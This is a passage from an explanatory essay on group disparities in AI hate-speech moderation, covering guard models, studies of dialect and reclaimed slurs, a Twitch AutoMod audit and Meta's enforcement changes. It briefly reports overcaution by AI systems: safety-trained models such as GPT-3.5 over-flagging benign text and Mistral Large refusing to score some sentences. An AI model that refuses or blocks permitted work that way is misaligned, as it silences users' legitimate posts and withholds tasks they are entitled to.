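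The platform sends the model a prompt that contains the policy, the post and a question, such as whether the post violates the policy. The model can answer in words, or the platform can calculate a score from the probabilities of the possible answers. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, does the latter. If a and b are its logits for "Yes" and "No" as the next word, then

score = e^a / (e^a + e^b).

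For example, logits of 2 and 1 give a score of 0.73. The platform changes a rule by editing the prompt instead of collecting new labels. The literature review in *xList-Hate* (2026) finds that prompting has worked well across datasets from different regions and annotation cultures, but models often disagree about the same post.

ShieldGemma is a *guard model*, a language model with extra training for moderation. That training again uses a labelled dataset made for the task, so general models such as GPT-4o provide a cleaner test, although they too may have learned from toxicity datasets that are public on the web.

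Running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive. Platforms typically reserve large models for difficult cases that smaller ones can't settle, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026). So if a small classifier confidently removes a harmless tweet in AAE, the tweet never reaches the larger model, which then can't correct the mistake.

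### Where group differences can enter

One possible source of disparities is the text a model first learns language from. University of Chicago's *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* describes a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, which found that human monitoring had curbed the overt racism models absorb from this text but had no effect on their bias against the dialect.

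Safety training can also change how readily a model flags a post. Kath and colleagues describe experiments in which models trained mainly to follow instructions, such as Flan-T5, labelled too few texts abusive, while models trained with human feedback to be safe, such as GPT-3.5, labelled too many. Over-flagging creates a disparity only if it affects some groups more than others. For example, if a model over-flags posts containing slurs the most, people who use reclaimed slurs will be wrongly flagged more often.

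The wording of a model's policy also affects which posts it flags. The policy for Meta's guard model, LlamaGuard 3, prohibits text that "demeans or dehumanizes" people because of characteristics such as race, which wouldn't cover a friendly use of a reclaimed slur. ShieldGemma's policy explicitly mentions racial slurs. The same post could violate one policy and not the other, even if both models applied their rules perfectly.

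Other parts of the prompt can change which group a model protects. In an experiment reported by the University of Queensland (2026), the larger models were more sensitive to hate against the left when given a left-wing persona, and likewise for the right.

### The same sentences about 125 groups

Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, using over 1.3 million artificial sentences. They combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase, and often added a call to exclude or harm the group. They put each group's name into the same 7,668 hostile sentences, so any difference in one system's ratings of the groups comes from the name.

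The study tested four general-purpose models, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and Perspective API. The general-purpose models were deliberately given no definition of hate speech, so the results show what each model treats as hateful by default rather than how well it would follow a platform's policy.

Average scores for the hostile sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. The table shows the averages for two groups. The paper gives no figure for Mistral Large, the seventh system, on sentences about Christians.

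| | Christians | "Woke people" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation service | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Perspective API | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |

A higher score from one system doesn't necessarily mean that it flags more posts, because systems use different thresholds. Mistral's service flagged sentences that scored above about 0.63, and OpenAI's flagged those above about 0.40. The differences between groups within each system are more informative. OpenAI's service scored the same hostile sentences 0.40 higher on average when they were about Christians than when they were about "woke people", while the difference for Mistral's service was 0.03.

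Some of these differences may be intentional. Many policies protect people's religion but not their political views, and Fasching and Lelkes define hate speech as disparaging people for protected characteristics. Across the seven systems, hostile sentences had average scores of 0.82 for groups defined by sexual orientation and 0.79 for race, compared with 0.56 for education and 0.50 for interests, such as animal rights. But the list of groups includes slurs as well as neutral names, and slurs tend to raise scores, so part of the difference between categories may arise because some contain more slurs than others.

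The general models also gave a yes-or-no answer for each sentence, and Fasching and Lelkes estimated, for each group, the score at which the answer changed from "no" to "yes". For Mistral Large, this was about 0.4 for Christians, 0.5 for Asian people and above 0.6 for anti-Black slurs. A hostile sentence that scored 0.45 would usually count as hate speech if it was about Christians but not if it was about Asian people. A platform could avoid this inconsistency by applying its own threshold to the scores, but the scores would still differ between groups.

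The most extreme estimates are less reliable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o labeled nearly every sentence containing the most severe anti-Black slur as hate speech, so their estimated boundary for that slur was effectively zero and was based on very few "no" answers. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs.

### Friendly sentences, with and without slurs

The results were much better for positive sentences without slurs. Mean scores were below 0.02 for the four general models and OpenAI's moderation service, and around 0.1 for Perspective and Mistral's service. The classifier that Garg and colleagues started with in 2018 gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98. This suggests that a system can largely avoid false alarms on simple statements about groups without anyone balancing a toxicity dataset.

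A few of the 125 groups could still have high scores even when the average is low. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's service averaged 0.03. The high score is not clearly wrong, since praise for the Klan is harmful. Like Dixon and colleagues' templates, the sentences are also simpler than most real comments.

The systems disagreed much more about sentences such as "All [slur] are great people". Sentences with the most severe anti-Black slur scored 0.62 on average, compared with 0.53 for antisemitic slurs and 0.52 for homophobic ones. Average scores for sentences with anti-Black slurs ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0.02 to 0.14 with OpenAI's moderation service.

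Fasching and Lelkes treat these sentences as hidden hate speech, so they would regard OpenAI's low scores as misses. But a Black writer using a reclaimed slur might regard Claude's high scores as false alarms. The test can't show which view is right because the sentences contain no information about the writer. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* says the two researchers are now comparing the systems' results with people's judgements.

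In 2024, Dorn and Kezar studied slurs used by gender-queer people. They found that language models routinely mislabelled reclaimed slurs, according to USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024). In an earlier study, Dorn found that tweets by people from less represented gender groups received higher toxicity scores. Differences in what people write could explain part of this gap, as with the drag queens' tweets.

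### Showing the model who wrote the post

To interpret a reclaimed slur, a moderator may need to know who wrote it. In *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, Davidson (2026) tested models that can process this information because they accept images as well as text. Davidson gave the models a hate speech policy and simulated social media posts, and compared their decisions with those of 1,854 people.

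A companion paper with the same number of participants, Davidson (2025), in *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks*, describes such an experiment in detail. Davidson wrote 50 short posts with the help of GPT-4 and varied them in several ways:

- the slur or insult, if any, including a reclaimed spelling of the n-word and an anti-white slur
- whether the post also contained a swear word
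- the author's name and profile picture, which indicated a Black or white man or woman, or an anonymous user
- whether another user had replied, and whether the reply agreed
- the number of likes.

This produced 210,000 different posts. Each American adult in the study saw 15 random pairs of posts along with a policy used by X, and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to violate the policy. Because the features varied independently, the effect of an author's race is the difference between how often people chose posts by Black authors and posts by white authors. A researcher can calculate the same difference for a model and compare it with the human one.

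A 2026 paper by Davidson found that larger, more advanced models judged posts in context and agreed closely with people, but it also found biases related to demographics and particular words, especially in smaller models. In Davidson's earlier audit, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, GPT-4o took the race of a post's author into account when judging racist language and reclaimed slurs, much as human annotators did.

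Changing the prompt could increase the models' sensitivity to context but couldn't eliminate it. This suggests that telling a model to ignore an author's race may not be enough to stop race from affecting its decisions. In the companion experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning often turned to details such as the user's identity when both posts were equally offensive. A platform could withhold the name and photograph instead, but the model would then have less information to help it recognise a reclaimed slur.

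This experiment also can't measure false positive rates, because the models choose between two posts instead of deciding whether to remove each one. A model that would remove both posts can make the same choice as a model that would keep both. A model that agrees with the participants isn't necessarily fair, either. If they were harsher towards Black authors, the model would be too.

The companion experiment hardly tests dialect, since its only feature associated with AAE is the one reclaimed spelling. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) tested dialect more directly by adding explicit or implicit signs of the speaker's ethnicity to texts. Four language models changed some of their hate speech labels as a result, and how often they did so varied with the ethnicity, the type of sign and the size of the model. Together with the earlier evidence that most language models rate AAE as slightly more toxic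 than standard American English, this result suggests that a dialect disparity can arise without a skewed toxicity dataset.

### Guard models and reclaimed slurs

Extra training for moderation doesn't reliably help with reclaimed slurs. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems and four general models on Chance and colleagues' 300 posts containing the n-word, the f-word or the b-word. In about 59% of the posts, most of the community annotators considered the slur reclaimed.

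A program that always answered "reclaimed" would therefore be right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service beat it, and only after receiving extra definitions. The moderation service's result is hard to interpret because the paper describes the service as returning scores but also reports written explanations from it. Neither the moderation systems nor the general models were consistently better.

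The guard model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Its developers designed it mainly to screen conversations with chatbots, so this may only mean that it is unsuited to social media posts. LlamaGuard 3's errors are harder to excuse because its written definition of hate doesn't seem to cover reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word, yet it often flagged them and nearly always classified them as hate.

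The systems generally performed worst on the n-word and best on the b-word. For the n-word, agreement with the annotators (Cohen's kappa) was negative for nearly every system and reached 0.04 at most. With 100 posts per slur, values slightly below zero aren't clearly different from chance, but they give no evidence that the systems can recognise reclaimed uses of the word.

Two features of the test may exaggerate the difference between slurs. The annotators agreed least about the n-word, so the majority label is probably a less reliable standard for that slur. The annotators also labelled each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group, whereas the models' basic prompt contained only the task definition, so the models may have had to infer whether the author belonged.

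Chance and Chang then added explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. Most of the resulting changes in Gemma 2's labels were correct, but most of the changes in Llama 3's labels were wrong. The models' explanations also began to repeat the wording of the definitions, whichever label the models gave. WildGuard and LlamaGuard 3 didn't respond to the definitions, because their output formats are fixed.

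ShieldGemma improved the most after the researchers added a sentence to its policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 score for identifying reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, which is still poor, because a program that always answered "reclaimed" would score 0.74.

The added sentence lowered ShieldGemma's average violation score by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model didn't become better at telling the two apart. That may be slightly too harsh, since the two averages moved 0.07 further apart. Still, the lower scores for derogatory posts mean the model would probably miss more abuse.

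### Instructing a model to give equal scores

A platform can also use a prompt to target the disparity directly. *When to Invoke* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called FairToT and tests it on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B. The method inserts different groups into the same hostile sentence and asks the model to score each version. If the scores differ too much, a second prompt tells the model to judge the sentence without regard to the group and to keep all the scores within 0.02 of each other.

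To decide when to use the second prompt, the method calculates

R = 0.5 × (S / 0.25) + 0.5 × E,

where S is the variance of one sentence's scores across groups. E measures how much the effect of naming each group varies from sentence to sentence, averaged over groups. The second prompt applies when R is at least 0.35.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the correction reduced the average variance between groups on one dataset from 0.11–0.12 to around 0.0001 or less. But the prompt practically guarantees this result, because it instructs the model to add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 to successive scores, and the variance of those three numbers is 0.000067. Most of the reported variances after correction are between 0.000066 and 0.000074, so they mainly show that the models followed the instruction.

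Equalizing scores can also reduce protection. In one of the paper's examples, the correction changes a sentence's score from 0.88 to 0.72 when it targets Black people, from 0.69 to 0.71 when it targets white people, and from 0.82 to 0.73 when it targets immigrants. At a threshold of 0.8, the original model would flag the versions about Black people and immigrants, but the corrected model would flag none of the three.

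By the paper's formula, that example shouldn't trigger a correction. The variance of the three original scores is 0.0063, so the first term of R is only 0.013. E would have to be about 0.67 to bring R up to 0.35, and the highest average E in the main results is 0.24. The very low variances after correction also suggest that the researchers applied the second prompt to nearly every sentence, not just those with large differences.

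Ren and colleagues tested only hateful sentences and didn't measure accuracy. A model that gave every sentence a score of 0.02 would count as perfectly fair by their measures while missing all the abuse. Like identity swapping, the method also works poorly on sentences whose hostility depends on the group they name, such as the remark about needing new locks.

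## Evidence from live platforms and the people they moderate

On a live platform, a classifier's score only partly determines whether a post stays up. The company writes the rules and picks the threshold. A word list may block a post before the model scores it, other users may report it, and a moderator may restore it after an appeal. Any of these steps can create a disparity that masking words or balancing the model's training data wouldn't remove, and benchmarks omit most of these steps.

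### Twitch's chat filter

Twitch viewers chat by text while they watch live video. The platform's AutoMod tool uses machine learning to hold back suspicious messages and show them to the channel's moderators. Streamers can set its strictness separately for hate about disability, women, race or religion, and sexuality or gender.

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod inside the product, whereas other audits of commercial services send text to a programming interface. They opened channels that only they could see. One bot posted comments, another recorded which ones appeared in the chat, and a third recorded which ones AutoMod held and why. They sent more than 107,000 comments from four datasets, with all four filters at their strictest setting.

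| Dataset | Hateful messages blocked | Benign messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate (written to fool classifiers) | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod let through 94% of the hateful messages in the Implicit Hate Corpus. On DynaHate, it blocked hateful and benign messages at the same rate, so it did no better than blocking at random. Stricter settings improved performance by only about 1% over the mildest active one. Seven open language models given Twitch's guidelines caught between 72% and 86% of hateful messages in a test where AutoMod caught 24%. Better detection is therefore possible, although a live chat also needs decisions almost instantly.

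AutoMod seems to depend heavily on slurs and swearing. About 90% of the hateful messages it missed contained no profanity. Shukla and colleagues took 110 of these messages, checked that none contained a slur, and replaced each group's name with a slur for that group. The slurs caused Twitch to block all 110 messages, which were already hostile without them.

The same behavior also blocks harmless messages. Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words in an empowering or affectionate sense if the intent is clear. To test whether AutoMod allows them too, the researchers picked 20 sensitive expressions that aren't slurs and had GPT-4o write educational or empowering statements with them. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the statements at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. These rates don't apply to ordinary chat, because the researchers chose the expressions for being sensitive. AutoMod let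 through 98% of ToxiGen's benign sentences. But people discussing their own group's experiences probably need such expressions more often than others do.

AutoMod blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether the team sent them alone or mixed with 100 benign ones, which suggests that it judges each message separately. If so, it can't use the rest of the conversation to recognise an affectionate insult.

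Some messages disappeared before they reached AutoMod. Most contained particular slurs, so Shukla and colleagues suspect that Twitch uses a site-wide blocklist. The list seems to account for about 55% of the blocked hate about sexuality and gender, but less than 2% of the blocked misogyny. Balancing a model's training data can't change which messages a blocklist removes. The audit can't show how much of the reliance on slurs comes from skewed data, the blocklist or deliberate caution.

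Differences between target groups are also hard to interpret. Overall, AutoMod blocked hate against men, Black people and mentally disabled people more often than hate against other groups. But its disability filter caught 44% of the relevant messages in DynaHate and 3% in ToxiGen. With so much variation between datasets, a gap between two groups may only reflect how many of the test messages about each group contained slurs.

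### Who reports losing posts and accounts

The Twitch study used bots, which have no race, gender or politics. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco et al., 2021) instead surveyed 909 American adults, including 250 Black, 151 transgender and 155 conservative or very conservative participants. Participants reported whether a social media site had taken down their content or account within the last year for reasons they disagreed with.

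| Participants | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Very conservative | 34% | 14% |
| Moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Black | – | 16% |
| White | – | 10% |
| All 909 | 29% | 12% |

The team recruited extra people from minorities and extra conservatives, so the last row doesn't describe Americans in general. After adjustment for age, income, education and other traits, the odds of losing content were 3.2 times as high for trans people as for others, and 1.8 times as high for conservatives as for moderates. Black participants had 2.5 times the odds of losing an account that white participants had. Black participants' odds of losing content were 1.4 times as high, but the 95% interval of 0.99 to 2.06 is consistent with anything from no difference to a doubling.

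In a second survey, 207 people from these three groups described what the sites had removed. Among conservatives, 20% described clear misinformation and 19% described posts about Covid-19, with some overlap. Among trans participants, 21% had lost posts as "adult" content that seemed to follow the site's rules, and 15% had lost posts criticising a dominant group. One had written "Men are trash" on Facebook about their own sexual assault. Another had come out as transgender in a post that was removed within an hour. Among Black participants, 11% had lost posts about racism or racial justice, such as one urging white people to confront racist relatives.

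Haimson and colleagues conclude that conservative participants mostly lost posts that broke the rules, while trans and Black participants mostly lost posts that were allowed or borderline. That fits the participants' descriptions of their posts, but the researchers couldn't see the posts themselves. The researchers also disclose that they are all politically liberal and that none of them is Black. Many of the removals were unrelated to toxicity, such as those of surgery photographs, medical claims and, in one case, cat videos that a site had classified as sexual.

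### What self-reports can't separate

A gap in self-reported removals can appear even if the classifier makes errors at the same rate for everyone. Suppose a site wrongly removes one in 1,000 posts, whoever writes them. Someone who posts 300 times a year has a 26% chance of losing at least one post, and someone who posts 600 times has a 45% chance. Those are almost exactly the rates of removal that cisgender and trans participants reported. I don't know of any evidence that the trans participants posted twice as much, but the survey didn't ask how often people posted.

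A platform's rules can also cause removals. If a site bans insults against men, then a classifier that flags "Men are trash" has applied the rule correctly, and the complaint is about the rule. Other users can cause removals too, by reporting people they dislike, and three participants described organised reporting campaigns against them. About 68% of those who had lost content thought the platform had removed it, 23% blamed another user acting as a moderator, and 14% didn't know.

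Another difficulty is that the question covered only removals that people disagreed with. If two people lose similar posts and one accepts the decision, only the person who objects appears in the data. Users also have to guess at causes when sites don't explain removals clearly, and Mayworm et al. describe how they form folk theories to do so.

Separating these causes would require a platform's own records of how many posts each group wrote, what triggered each removal, and whether an independent reviewer agreed with it. Facebook seems to have had some of this information. Haimson and colleagues cite a press account of 2019 research at the company, which found that a proposed system for Instagram would automatically disable Black users' accounts 50% more often than white users'. According to that account, managers stopped the research. The 50% figure does not show whether the system would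 have made more errors on Black users' accounts, because it counts all disabled accounts, including any disabled correctly.

### Facebook's group-blind rules

Facebook's rules prohibit attacks based on characteristics such as race, sex and religion, whichever group the attack targets. An insult against white people therefore breaks the same rule as the same insult against Black people. A classifier that enforces such a rule can still read the words "white" and "men", so applying one rule to every group is different from hiding an attribute from a model.

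According to The Daily Beast's *Facebook Censor Rules Don’t Protect ‘Subset’ Groups From Hate Speech*, internal documents showed in 2017 that Facebook's rules, applied literally, protected "white men" but not "black children", because age wasn't a protected characteristic. Facebook has since added protection for age when a post mentions it together with a characteristic such as race.

Two Washington Post investigations, also based on internal documents, describe how group-blind rules affected automated enforcement. In the later one, from November 2021, Dwoskin, Tiku and Timberg cite an April 2020 document according to which roughly 90% of hate speech takedowns concerned contempt, inferiority or disgust towards white people and men. The period this figure covers is unclear. Yet in 2019, 55% of the content that users reported as most harmful targeted Black people, Muslims, Jews or LGBTQ people.

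Facebook's researchers found several reasons for the mismatch. The rules treated all targets alike, and the software concentrated on common, milder remarks such as "men are pigs" rather than rarer, more harmful ones. The company had also decided against deleting many slurs automatically, because the software couldn't reliably recognise friendly or reclaimed uses. This spared harmless uses but left more racist abuse online. Twitch seems to have made the opposite choice, with filters that stop slurs but also block harmless uses.

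The 90% figure is not an error rate, because deleting "Men are pigs" was correct under Facebook's own rules. A classifier could score perfectly on a benchmark labelled under those rules and still mostly flag insults against men and white people.

The company's headline statistic did not show this. In 2019, the company said its software found more than 80% of hate speech before users reported it. Meta calls this figure the proactive rate, and it covers only the violations the company ends up finding. If software finds 95 hateful posts, users report five more, and nobody notices another 900, the proactive rate is 95%. Catching more remarks like "men are pigs" raises the rate even if the software misses just as many attacks on Muslims as before.

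In December 2019, Facebook's researchers proposed that the software automatically delete hate speech only when it targeted Black, Jewish, LGBTQ, Muslim or multiracial people, while still deleting direct threats against anyone. They had asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples, and almost all of the ten rated worst targeted minorities. Executives rejected most of the plan in February 2020, objecting that it protected too few groups. It would have ended automatic deletion of hate speech against women and Mexicans. A document prepared for one executive also warned of resistance from "conservative partners".

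They did approve a smaller change. *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020) reports that the software now treated contempt for "whites", "men" and "Americans" as "low-sensitivity" and stopped deleting it automatically, which meant about 10,000 fewer deletions a day. The written rules stayed the same. *Facebook changing ‘race-blind’ hate speech policy* (The Vibes, 2020) notes that Facebook would still remove such posts if users reported them and they broke the rules.

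The software had often removed Black users' posts about racism because they criticised white people. The change, which depended on the software recognising the target, probably spared some of these posts. But neither investigation reports error rates by group from before and after the change, and some Black users said in late 2020 that removals were becoming more frequent.

Facebook defended itself by saying that hate speech against underrepresented groups can be the most harmful and that it had focused its technology on that speech. It also pointed to new bans on blackface, Holocaust denial and stereotypes about Jewish control of the media. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that adopting the full plan would have meant fewer automatic removals of hate speech, including hate speech against women and multiracial people. His point about women matches the reported plan, but his point about multiracial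 people doesn't, since they were one of the five groups the plan covered.

### Changes since January 2025

Meta, Facebook's parent company, rewrote its rules in January 2025, dropping explicit bans on comparing women to household objects and on calling transgender people "it". Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025) also reports that users can now call ethnic groups "filth", but that is less certain, because the current text of Meta's *Hateful Conduct* still prohibits insults about "dirtiness".

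The current rules remain group-blind in most respects. They prohibit calling people of any race stupid, including white people, and comparing either men or women to pigs. But they now let users allege mental illness on the basis of gender or sexual orientation, and argue on religious grounds for excluding gay people from teaching or military jobs. A post calling gay people mentally ill is therefore allowed, while the same post about Muslims is not. A classifier that passes the first post and flags the second is enforcing the rules accurately, so balancing its training data would not protect gay users from that remark.

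Meta also changed how it enforces the rules, and now relies more on user reports for less severe violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes turning off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raising thresholds and sometimes requiring several reviews before a removal. The company says these steps halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States within a quarter, and it later put the reduction at more than 75%. Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in early 2025, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Because the rules, the thresholds and the use of automation all changed together, their separate effects can't be determined from that drop.

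Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports precision, the share of removals that were correct, of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. The overview doesn't break these figures down by group. If a fifth of removals affected Black users and 30% of those were mistakes, compared with 5% of the rest, overall precision would still be 90%. The figures also cover every kind of violation, from nudity to drug sales, so they are weak evidence about hate speech.

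Relying on user reports may shift errors from wrongful removals to missed abuse. According to Fortune (2025), Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, is more worried about this change than about the end of the company's fact-checking programme. In early 2026, the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, reported 253 accounts and posts it considered hateful or extremist, and Instagram removed 7% of them, according to Israel National News. The League selected and judged the items itself, so the remaining 93% can't all be counted as mistakes. Meta rejects the claim that its 2025 changes fuelled antisemitic content (The Jerusalem Post, *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*).

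Reports can also be used against the people they are meant to protect. Tamela Gordon, who ran a Facebook group for about 115 Black women, told the Washington Post in 2020 that other people were constantly reporting its members. Appeals correct some wrongful removals, but only for users who appeal. Meta restored fewer posts after appeals in early 2025, which could mean that it made fewer mistakes or only that it removed fewer posts. The appeal process for accounts is also in dispute. In June 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, said that the way the company bans accounts raises "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).
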